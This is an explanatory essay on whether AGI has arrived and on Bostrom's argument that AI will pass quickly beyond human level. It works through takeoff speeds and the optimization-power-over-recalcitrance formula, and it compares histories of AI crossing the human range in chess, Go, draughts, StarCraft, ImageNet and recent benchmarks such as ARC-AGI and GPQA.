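Claims that AGI has arrived also predate Astra. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* recalls that researchers who tested GPT-4 reported "sparks" of AGI. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compared early language models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was far slower and less reliable than today's machines but could already run many kinds of program. On this view, AI becomes general first and improves later. This is a coherent way to date AGI, but it sets the date so early that the machine might be poor at most jobs. GPT-4 scored only 27% on the ten abilities.

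If we instead wait to call a machine generally intelligent until it matches people at everything, the date depends on its weakest ability. By then its other abilities will have had years to improve. The first machine with an adult's memory and judgment might already calculate, read and write code far better than any person. So AI may never pass through a stage where it is only as capable as a human at everything.

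The philosopher P. D. Magnus is more sceptical in *Turing cycles* (2026). He thinks human-level intelligence is "a complicated grab bag of abilities" and that the history of intelligence testing shows how easily people mistake it for a single thing. So AI may have it in one sense and not in another. This is a good reason to report abilities separately, but an employer can still meaningfully ask a broader question, such as whether a system could do all of a particular person's job.

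### Disagreements about facts and definitions

If both sides would still disagree about whether a system is generally intelligent after watching it work for a year, their dispute is probably about definitions rather than facts.

Chen and colleagues agree with their critics that the models of early 2026 did not start work unprompted, made false statements and had no bodies. They disagree about whether a system with those limitations can be generally intelligent. No experiment will settle that question, or whether one missing ability should disqualify a system, or whether a system should have to match a typical person, a well-educated adult or the best human at each task.

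Researchers could test reliability by putting a model into several organisations it had never encountered and giving it the same goals and information as a new employee. They could change the goals halfway through, compare the model's results with the employee's after six months, and record how often each was confident but wrong. Models might do as well as people, or they might do well only on clearly defined tasks. Astra's success at unfamiliar games makes the first outcome more likely than it seemed at the start of 2026, but those games have fixed rules, so it doesn't rule out the second.

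The dispute over how models produce their answers involves both kinds of disagreement. Researchers can investigate whether a model solves a problem by a general method or by a shortcut that happens to work in the test. This matters to everyone who uses the model, because one that relies on a shortcut is likely to fail on other problems. But if the model turned out to use a general method that was nothing like a human's, Maudlin would still hesitate to call it intelligent and Chen and his co-authors would not, even though both sides would expect the same performance from it.

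## What is Bostrom's argument that human level is a waypoint?

Bostrom's argument is about what happens after AI reaches human level. It does not depend on whether AI has already done so, and most of his reasoning would be the same if the milestone were two centuries away. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) compares progress in AI to a railway journey. Human-level machine intelligence is one station, and machine intelligence above human level is the next, a short distance further on. He writes that the train "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station" and is "likely to swoosh right by".

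Bostrom's image of the train combines two claims, that AI can advance beyond human level and that it is likely to do so quickly. He gives separate reasons for each, and his reasons for the first are stronger.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Turing, who proposed imitating a person as a test for machines, expected them to overtake us. In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he said that once machines began to think, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He added that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

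In a 1965 passage that Bostrom quotes, the mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime codebreaking team, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Good started with a machine already far more capable than people and didn't explain how a machine of ordinary human ability would get that far. Bostrom devotes much of his argument to explaining that step.

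In a 1993 essay, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" for the change and predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Bostrom avoids the word because people have used it in so many senses.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument as a series of premises. He argued that human-level AI would lead to AI above human level, provided that people had built it by a method they could extend. Parents can produce a human-level mind but can't extend their method to produce a much cleverer one, whereas engineers who reach human level by improving a program can probably go on improving it. In the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), an online series about Bostrom's book, one reader asked why engineers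 couldn't stop at human level, for example by fixing an AI's design permanently in its chips. Another reader replied that anyone who had worked out how to reach human level would probably know enough to keep going.

Bostrom begins his book with economic history, though he places little weight on it. The economist Robin Hanson estimated that the world economy took 224,000 years to double in hunter-gatherer societies, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. It is hard to imagine humans running an economy that grew so fast, so some people take the pattern as a sign that machine intelligence is coming. But two jumps are very few to extrapolate from, and Bostrom says there are better reasons to take the idea seriously.

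### Room above the brain

Bostrom's best reason for thinking that machines can surpass us is that the brain's limits come from biology, and computers do not share them. *Superintelligence* compares the two:

| | Human brain | Electronic computer |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of one element | About 200 cycles a second | About 2 billion cycles a second |
| Speed of signals | At most 120 metres a second | Up to 300 million metres a second |
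| Largest size if any two parts can exchange signals within 10 milliseconds | 0.11 cubic metres | About the size of a dwarf planet |

Signal speed limits how large a brain can be. At 120 metres a second, a signal travels 0.6 metres in five milliseconds, so two parts of a brain that need to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds can be no more than 0.6 metres apart. A sphere that wide has a volume of 0.11 cubic metres, about eighty times that of a human brain, so something other than signal speed keeps the brain small. Bostrom mentions the size of the skull and the energy that brain tissue needs as the more obvious limits, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse and draw its power from the grid.

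These figures do not mean that a computer thinks ten million times faster than a person, because a neuron does more than a transistor does in one cycle, and the brain makes up for its slow parts by using billions of them at once. Bostrom said in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of computers. The brain's slowness matters most for tasks that must be done one step at a time. He estimates that anything the brain does in less than a second can involve little more than a hundred sequential steps.

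Software also has advantages that brains lack. Engineers can change one part of a program, see what happens and undo the change, while a surgeon can't add neurons to a patient's brain just to see whether they help. A copy of a program keeps what the original learned and can start work within minutes, whereas a newborn child knows nothing of what its parents learned. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of one AI pooling their memories every hour, so that each knows what the others have discovered. He notes that the copies would need to store memories in a standard format. Companies can already copy language models, but copies of GPT-5 would have had little to pool because the model scored zero for storing long-term memories.

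More computing power does not guarantee more intelligence. Bostrom points out that elephants and whales probably have more computing power than we do. He concludes that much of human achievement depends on special features of our brains, such as those that allow complex language. Some people can't recognise a simple tune although the rest of their mind works normally, which suggests that music also depends on specialised circuits. Bostrom argues that there may be equally useful talents for which no human has the circuits. An AI might have built-in support for engineering or business strategy, as we have for seeing, and find such work as easy as we find recognising a face.

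A machine might be superintelligent by thinking faster than we do, by combining many minds, or by thinking better. Bostrom argues that any one of these would eventually be enough to develop the others, since a large group of fast human-level researchers could look for a better design. But he expects some problems to need better minds rather than more of them, just as an office full of hack writers might never produce a great novel.

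The neuroscientist Christof Koch agrees that intelligence can exceed the human level. In his review for Scientific American, *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, he says that no natural law makes humans as intelligent as they could be, and that no discernible principle would prevent an AI from surpassing every living person in intelligence. This falls short of proof, because nobody has a good theory of intelligence from which such a principle might follow. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if the first animal to build computers were also the most intelligent thing that physics allows.

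None of this says anything about speed. Physics also allows a bridge across the Atlantic, and nobody is about to finish one.

### The village idiot and Einstein

Bostrom's best-known argument about speed is that AI would pass quickly from the level of an ordinary person to beyond that of a brilliant one, because the two levels are close together. In a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he says that most people picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Albert Einstein or the physicist Edward Witten far away at the other. He thinks a better line would start at zero. On that line, AI takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and still more to reach that of the village idiot, but it passes Witten only "a few moments later."

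The picture comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) credits Yudkowsky and gives the rest of the idea, that Einstein is probably closer to the village idiot than to a superintelligence.

In the talk, Bostrom supports the picture by comparing Witten with Kanzi, an ape who learned to use 200 symbols for words. Their brains are much alike, although Witten's is larger and may have a few extra tricks in its wiring. The differences can't be very complicated, because only about 250,000 generations separate the two from their last common ancestor, and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve. Yet these differences take us "from broken-off tree branches to intercontinental ballistic missiles". The differences between two human brains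 must be smaller still, so an engineer who had built something equal to the village idiot would already have built nearly everything needed to match Einstein.

This is good evidence that human minds are close together in design. It is weaker evidence that AI will move quickly from one design to another, because a small change can be hard to find. Engineers could spend decades looking for a missing idea even if it took only a few lines of code to write down.

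AI has also not moved along the line in the order that Bostrom's picture suggests. Bostrom notes that a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when robots still struggled to move around in natural surroundings, which a mouse does easily. He quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who was struck that AI could do most things that require thinking but few of those that people and animals do without thinking. If AI is at Witten's level in one ability and below a mouse's in another, it has no single position on the line. The picture then has to apply to one ability at a time, and AI's record on particular tasks can show whether it is right.

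The claim that intelligence can extend far beyond Einstein's depends on the advantages computers have over brains, not on how narrow the range of human intelligence is.

Uneven abilities make a pause at human level less likely. As Grace points out, by the time a machine could match people at everything, it would already be far better than them at many things.

### Machines that help to build machines

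Bostrom argued well before his book that the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence would be short. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997) gives several reasons, only one of which requires AI to do any research.

The simplest way past human level is faster hardware. If computers double in speed every 18 months, an AI that matches a human today will think twice as fast in a year and a half without anyone improving its software. After five doublings, or seven and a half years, it will be 32 times as fast and do a year's thinking in about eleven days. Bostrom calls a mind with roughly human abilities but much higher speed a "weak superintelligence". The argument assumes that chips keep improving at the same rate, and in the same paper he says the trend probably has little predictive power beyond about fifteen years.

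Another reason is that engineers could copy one AI's program, or the numbers it acquired in training, into the next, whereas a surgeon can't quickly pass on twenty years of skill to a student. Each new AI could therefore start with the abilities of the best earlier one. Bostrom also expects investors to spend much more once AI can do human work, because each improvement would then be worth more to them.

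His remaining reason is the feedback loop Good described, in which AIs help build better AIs, which in turn help build better ones. This loop could begin before AI reaches human level in general. In the book, Bostrom allows for a system that is worse than people in most respects but especially good at programming and AI research. Such a system might fail a Turing test and be unable to do most jobs, but still speed up the research that leads to its successors.

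The loop also depends on how much the AI costs to run. Grace distinguishes a machine that can do human work at any price from one that can do it for a human wage. A laboratory would gain little by copying an artificial researcher that cost a million dollars a day to run, but it could run thousands of them at ten dollars a day each. AI might therefore match human researchers some years before it sped up research much, because it was too expensive.

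All of this assumes that people will want to keep developing AI. The 1997 paper argues that they will, because each step towards superintelligence brings large profits and has military uses, and opponents have no natural place to draw a line. Bostrom thinks strong political forces might oppose further development once AI reaches human level, but he expects it to continue because competition and curiosity would make a collective ban hard to agree on and enforce. This political judgment could be wrong even if every technical part of his argument is right.

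### The formula for speed

In the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sums up the question of speed in a formula, which Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, gives as follows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, including the system's own effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. It is low if programmers can double a program's speed by fixing an obvious mistake, and high if, after years of such work, they need months to gain another 1%.

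In symbols, the formula is dI/dt = O/R, where I is intelligence, t is time, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance. Intelligence can follow very different paths depending on how O and R change as the system improves.

**Both stay constant.** A research team of fixed size makes improvements that never get easier or harder. If O = c and R = k, then

I(t) = I₀ + (c/k)t

where I₀ is the starting level. Intelligence rises by the same amount each year, so growth is linear.

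**Power grows with intelligence.** The system now does the research itself, so a system that is twice as intelligent contributes twice as much effort. If O = aI and R is still k, then dI/dt = (a/k)I, and

I(t) = I₀e^((a/k)t)

This is exponential growth. Like money at compound interest, intelligence doubles at regular intervals.

**Power grows and recalcitrance falls.** Each improvement now also makes the next one easier. If O = aI as before but R = b/I, then dividing one by the other gives dI/dt = (a/b)I², and

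I(t) = I₀ ÷ (1 − (a/b)I₀t)

The bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero when t = b/(aI₀), so intelligence grows without limit as that date approaches.

Suppose that in each case intelligence starts at 1, meaning human level, and is at first rising at a rate of 0.5 a year:

| Years after the start | Both constant | Power grows | Power grows and recalcitrance falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
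| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 1.95 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 | No finite value |

The last column doubles after a year, then after six months, then after three, and because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. No real machine could do this, because it would run out of chips or electricity, and the assumptions would fail well before the second year ended. But growth might be faster than exponential for a while before then.

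The formula doesn't always produce an explosion. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels out the extra power, and a self-improving machine makes only linear progress. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, progress slows down even as the machine gets better at research. Self-improvement therefore leads to an explosion only if the difficulty of further gains stays low enough, which the formula doesn't determine.

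It is also unclear what units to measure intelligence in. One reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* asked how we should compare the intelligence of computers with different amounts of power. A machine that calculates twice as fast might be twice as intelligent, or only slightly more so, because it can forecast the weather just a few days further ahead. The choice of unit affects the shape of the curve. If we measured intelligence on a scale that rose by one point whenever the quantity in the formula doubled, the exponential column would become a straight line. We can't measure recalcitrance independently either, because we can estimate it only by comparing effort with results. The formula shows which assumptions lead to which kind of growth, but nobody can put today's figures into it and calculate a date.

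### Why improvement might be easy near human level

Bostrom's argument that AI would pass quickly through human level depends on recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, being low around that point. One reason he gives is that an AI might reach human level with resources still unused. If its programmers had got it there on modest hardware, they could speed it up at once by buying much more. If it could suddenly read as well as a person but far faster, it could quickly learn a great deal from the internet.

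A reader of *Superintelligence 6* doubted that these resources would still be available. An AI that reads very fast would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level, and developers who could improve a system by buying cheap hardware would already have bought it. This 2014 objection fits the history of language models rather well. Developers trained them on enormous amounts of text and spent heavily on computers while the models were still far below human level in many ways. This makes a sudden leap from these two sources less likely, though it doesn't rule out other easy gains.

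Another reader replied that using up these gains early would not make AI stop at human level. If an AI already has speed, a vast store of knowledge and the ability to run many copies of itself, and lacks only the quality of human thought, it will be well ahead of any person once it gains that too. So if the objection is right, AI is less likely to leap ahead just after reaching human level, but it is also less likely ever to be merely at human level.

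### The crossover and the takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes the point at which AI reaches human level from the crossover, the point beyond which a system's own actions, rather than the work of others, mainly drive its further improvement. He says a system may pass the crossover during the takeoff.

Suppose that human researchers supply four units of optimization power, and that the AI supplies one unit at human level and more in proportion as it improves. At human level, the AI does a fifth of the work. At four times human level it does half, which is the crossover, and at sixteen times it does four-fifths. Until the crossover, progress depends mostly on people and looks fairly ordinary. Copying the AI could make the crossover come much sooner, because a laboratory with a thousand researchers could double its effort by running a thousand artificial ones of equal ability.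 Doubling the effort might not come close to doubling the progress, however. According to Brundage, Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding makes a technology improve faster.

The takeoff covers a wider range of ability than the gap between the village idiot and Witten in Bostrom's TED talk. It begins at what Bostrom calls the human baseline, the ability of a representative adult with the information and technology available in developed countries in 2014. Later the system matches the combined intellectual ability of all humanity, and the takeoff ends only when the system is vastly beyond that, at what Bostrom calls strong superintelligence. Bostrom's prediction that AI will pass quickly through the human range is therefore compatible with a slow takeoff. An AI could overtake the cleverest person within weeks of reaching the baseline and still need many years to reach strong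 superintelligence.

He classifies takeoffs by how long they last:

| Takeoff | Length |
|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries |
| Moderate | Months or years |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days |

Bostrom cares about the length of the takeoff because it determines what people can do in the meantime. In a slow takeoff, governments can negotiate treaties, universities can train new kinds of expert, and people who are losing out can organise. There is time to try another policy if one fails. Bostrom thinks most earlier preparations would become obsolete, since people would find better solutions along the way. A fast takeoff could be over before anyone noticed anything unusual. It leaves hardly any time to deliberate, so only preparations made in advance would help. A moderate takeoff might leave time for emergency measures but probably not for a treaty that took ten years to negotiate.

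Bostrom would call a five-year takeoff moderate, not fast, even though it would be much faster than the Industrial Revolution.

### How confident Bostrom is

Bostrom is much more confident that superintelligence will soon follow human-level AI than he is about when human-level AI will arrive. In 1997 he set out a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. In a 2008 postscript to *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he wrote that a case could also be made against it and put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. In the book he reports a survey in which experts gave human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2075, and says this gives too little probability to later dates.

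Respondents to the same survey also estimated how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. Across all the groups, they gave it a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. One group of leading AI researchers gave only 5% and 50%. Bostrom says he considers it more likely than the respondents did that superintelligence would arrive relatively soon after human-level AI, though he gives no number there.

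Bostrom's wording varies with the audience. In his book, the train "might not" pause at human level, and in his TED talk it "doesn't stop". In a Vice article about him, the step to superintelligence "will be rapid". In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), a newspaper-style summary of his ideas, Bostrom says that human-level AI is very likely if science and technology keep advancing, and that superintelligence will follow shortly after. He adds that this is not certain, because some other dangerous technology or disaster might destroy us first.

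Bostrom states his view most carefully in the book's chapter on speed, where he writes that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded". Brundage, who admired the book, reads Bostrom as saying that we should treat a fast or moderate takeoff as a serious possibility. He thinks Bostrom makes a good case for that, but that the book "hardly settles the issue" of whether a rapid intelligence explosion would happen.

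## How long has AI taken to cross the human range?

Bostrom's picture of the village idiot and Einstein implies that a machine which matches a weak performer at some task will soon match the best human at it. We can check this for particular tasks, where we know roughly when AI reached each level, but not for intelligence as a whole. In most of the older cases, AI took decades to cross that range. On some recent tests, general-purpose models have gone from almost no success to better than the average person within a year, though part of that speed comes from how those tests are built.

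### Chess

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the past and likely future of AI, has compiled histories of several tasks. Its history of chess is the most useful because chess players have a precise scale of skill. A player's Elo rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and the gap between two ratings predicts how a game will go:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's lead in rating points, and a draw counts as half a win. A player with a 400-point lead should score about 91%.

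AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at 800 and the top of the human range at 2882, the highest rating anyone has reached (Magnus Carlsen, in 2014). An average player has about 1500 and a professional about 2200. A program had a rating of about 800 in 1957, and in 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902. The crossing therefore took 49 years:

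(2882 − 800) ÷ 49 ≈ 42 points a year

At that rate, a program needs about sixteen years to go from beginner to average player, sixteen more to become a professional, and another sixteen to overtake Carlsen. Each year's program would score only 56% against the previous year's.

Chess programs kept improving at about the same pace after they overtook people. The top program's rating rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in 2020, or about 47 points a year. The ratings of programs and people come from different lists, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign of a pause or a leap at the level of the world champion.

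The starting date is the weakest part of this history because it comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. Another unsourced graph puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950. The end date is also debatable. AI Impacts does not count Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, since winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall. Counting it would shorten the crossing, but only to 40 years.

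Chess can't test the other half of Bostrom's picture, the long climb to the level of the village idiot, because the first complete chess program already played like a human beginner. Scott Alexander suggests in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) that this is because the worst human players may be nearly as bad as possible. A mouse can't play chess, so there is no mouse level for a program to pass.

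### Other games

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds a similarly long crossing of more than thirty years. The first Go program dates from 1968, and by 1987 programs could play better than beginners. In May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. Grace also cites a version from that October, which beat the May version in 89 games out of 100 and so was very probably stronger than any human.

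Go programs spent decades of that time at amateur level and then passed through the professional range in months. Slate Star Codex points out that no program had beaten a professional in a fair game by September 2015, and that six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Bostrom's picture fits the top of the human range in Go much better than it fits the whole range.

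AI took about 38 years to cross the human range in draughts, from 1956 to 1994, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). Arthur Samuel showed his program on television in 1956, and a demonstration for IBM's shareholders reportedly raised the company's share price by fifteen points. AI Impacts takes this as weak evidence that the program could at least beat a novice, which would put it at the start of the human range. By 1994 a program called Chinook was close to the best human, Marion Tinsley. It drew six games with him that year before he withdrew because he had cancer, but it never beat him. In 2007 researchers solved the game by working out how either side can always force a draw.

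Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimates that AI took about twenty years to go from beginner level to a high professional level, though not the top of the human range, in StarCraft, a fast-moving war game. He dates beginner level to the game's release in 1998, because people who write StarCraft programs told him that a program could have beaten a new player even then. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional known as MaNa, who had finished about thirteenth in that year's championship circuit. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of 90,000 players on the European servers the following year. As many as 135 players could still have ranked above it.

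The result may also be partly due to how AlphaStar gave commands. Critics said it could do so faster and more accurately than any human, and Korzekwa thinks they were mostly right (*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, 2019). If so, AlphaStar could have won without being the better strategist.

### Recognising pictures

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. In its annual contest, a program gets five guesses at the category of each picture. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimated how well an untrained person does by having five people try the task. Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%, or a 19% error rate. The estimate for a trained person comes from a single annotator, who had studied many of the thousand categories and had a 5.1% error rate.

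A program called AlexNet passed the untrained level on ImageNet in 2012 with 15.3% errors, and another program passed the trained level in 2015 with 4.5%. The gap was only three years, but programs had needed at least fourteen years to reach the untrained level. The trained level is also rather modest. Nobody has practised ImageNet from childhood as champions do chess, so we don't know how well the best human could do.

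Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye, shows the opposite pattern. AI started close to specialist level but took two decades to reach it. An average specialist catches 82% of cases and correctly clears 95% of healthy eyes. The first automatic system, in 1996, caught 88.4% of cases but cleared only 83.5% of healthy eyes, so it gave more than three times as many false alarms as a specialist. In 2016 a Google system caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%, which put it on a par with specialists. Aysja Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, says this took about ten years, but her dates are twenty years apart.

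Matching the specialists on one set of images also didn't establish how well AI would perform in clinics. Retinal Physician, a trade journal, describes a later test of seven systems on more than 300,000 images from American veterans. The systems caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

| Task | Lower level | Upper level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) | Above the highest human rating (2006) | 49 |
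| Draughts | Probably beats novices (about 1956) | About level with the world champion (1994) | About 38 |
| Go | Better than a beginner (by 1987) | Better than the top-ranked player (2017) | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Could beat a new player (1998) | Beats a strong professional (2018) | About 20 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below a specialist (1996) | Level with specialists (2016) | 20 |
| ImageNet | Better than a typical untrained person (2012) | Better than one trained annotator (2015) | 3 |

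### How wide is the human range?

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that these crossings take a long time because people differ enormously in ability. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while somebody scored 100. A 1957 study found that the best scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. Physical abilities vary less. The fastest sprinters are about twice as fast as mediocre runners, and the fastest milers about four times as fast.

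Scores like those in the Putnam can exaggerate differences in ability. If every problem is slightly too hard for one student but not for a slightly better one, the first scores zero and the second gets full marks. Scientists' output depends on their funding and assistants as well as their ability.

AI may not take long to cross even a wide range of human performance. AI Impacts accepts Bostrom's point that human brains are much alike in design but doubts that we can learn much about the engineering from it. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people will differ in ability however hard it is to improve on a brain. Breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part will make it better. If so, we can't work out the speed of AI progress from the similarity of brains or the spread of test scores, and the histories of actual tasks are better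 evidence.

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander considers the possibility that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the gap between an average person and Einstein is huge. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, and the smallest brain was not much further in volume from a chimpanzee's than from the largest. If the gap is that large, AI improving at a steady pace would take a long time to cross the human range. But evolution produced this range quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists. Engineers might find it easy too, which should worry people who find a wide range reassuring. Alexander is unsure whether to believe any of this.

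### Recent general-purpose models

The older systems each did one thing, while today's models attempt almost any task that people can put into words or pictures. On several tasks, today's models have crossed the human range much faster than the older systems did.

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of one grid changing into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025) tested candidate puzzles on 407 people. At the launch, Johnivan (*New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'*, 2025) reported a human average of 60%. Some accounts give the human score as 100%, which means that at least two people solved each puzzle, not that anyone solved them all.

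In May 2025 the best model scored 3.0%, and Chollet and his co-authors regard anything below 5% as little more than noise. According to IntuitionLabs, a software consultancy, a system from the company Poetiq reached 54% that December, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026. In nine months, AI went from solving almost none of the puzzles to scoring well above the average tester. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), published in July, lists the test among those on which humans still do better, because it uses a score of 4.9% from the year before.

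The same paper records AI crossing the human range in science on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that people need advanced training to answer. Among the human scores that the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, has collected for the hardest version, two groups of specialists averaged 70% and 81%, while people with similar training in other sciences averaged 22%. The non-specialists scored below the 25% expected from guessing because this version keeps only questions that most such people got wrong. The best AI score rose by 48.9 points in a year, from about 39%, already above the non-specialists' average, to 87.7% in December 2024, above both specialist averages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also puts the leading models ahead of PhD-level experts on these questions.

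Medals provide a human baseline in mathematics contests. Chen and colleagues credit the leading models with gold-medal performance, and only about one competitor in twelve wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Scores vary widely even among capable people. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, a doctoral student in computer science scored 40% and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%.

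Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems, have risen quickly, but they don't show whether AI has crossed the human range, because nobody seems to have published a human score. OpenAI reports a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. QbitAI, a Chinese technology publication, put the best score at about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, though Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the test, has since corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43. The closest human figure comes from an easier selection of FrontierMath problems, which several teams, about 40 people in all, attempted for four and a half hours. In that time, 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team.

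To score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, a system must finish every level in no more moves than the median player who completed it. Most testers fell short of that. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, across 25 of the games. On one game, only two of fourteen players finished. Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness therefore doesn't mean it plays worse than most people, and its 99.9% with the Provider Adapter is far above what an ordinary player could manage.

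The choice of harness affects how fast this crossing appears to be. The Next Web admits that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that Sol scored about three times as high with memory features like those in the Provider Adapter. Even with the Standard harness throughout, the rise from almost nothing to Astra's score took only about four months.

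| Test | Human baseline | Earlier AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hardest version) | Specialists 70% and 81%; other scientists 22% | About 39% (late 2023) | 87.7% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average tester 60% | 3.0% (May 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | None found | About 5% (July 2025) | 98% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Median successful player 100% | 0.43% (May 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
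| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | Median successful player 100% | No comparable score | 99.9% (September 2026) |

AI has also become better at persuasion. One Useful Thing, a newsletter about AI, lists an early experiment in which people were more likely to agree with an AI after a debate than with an average human. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with experts. Their AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money. The experiments used different tasks, so they don't show exactly when AI crossed the human range, but it passed both average and expert humans within a few years.

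### Did progress slow near human level?

A single test soon becomes too easy to show whether progress is slowing, so researchers combine many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method rates each model's ability and each test's difficulty on the same scale, using the ratings that best fit all the scores. Two models can then be compared even if they have no tests in common.

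The best score on the index has risen steadily since 2024. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates a rise of about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate, and Epoch later put the rate at 14. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of nearly 16 points a year. During this time models overtook specialists on several technical tests.

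But the index has no mark for human level, so a gain of 15 points could be a tenth of the human range or all of it. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, Epoch fixes two models' scores at 130 and 150 and measures everything else relative to them.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add the missing human levels by treating groups of people as if they were models. On a closely related scale, it puts the average person at 0.55, a skilled generalist at 1.54, a specialist at 2.54 and a top performer at 4.53. By its estimate, models passed the average person in late 2022 and specialists in 2025, and would reach top performers in about October 2027, five years after the crossing began. The specialist scores halfway between the average person and the top performer, so half of this range lies above people most of us would call experts. The strongest model in the lab's data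 was GPT-5, so the forecast does not account for Astra.

The lab acknowledges that these positions are shaky. Most groups have only two to four scores, from studies with different time limits and rewards. The lab also had to leave out common-sense tests because including them placed the average person above the specialists. Ordinary people had taken mostly common-sense tests, which used to be hard for AI, while specialists had taken mostly science tests. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues more broadly that a curve can't show intelligence growing exponentially unless intelligence can be ranked in a single order from low to high.

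METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. According to IEEE Spectrum, METR times people on various tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and finds the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, reports time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from later that year.

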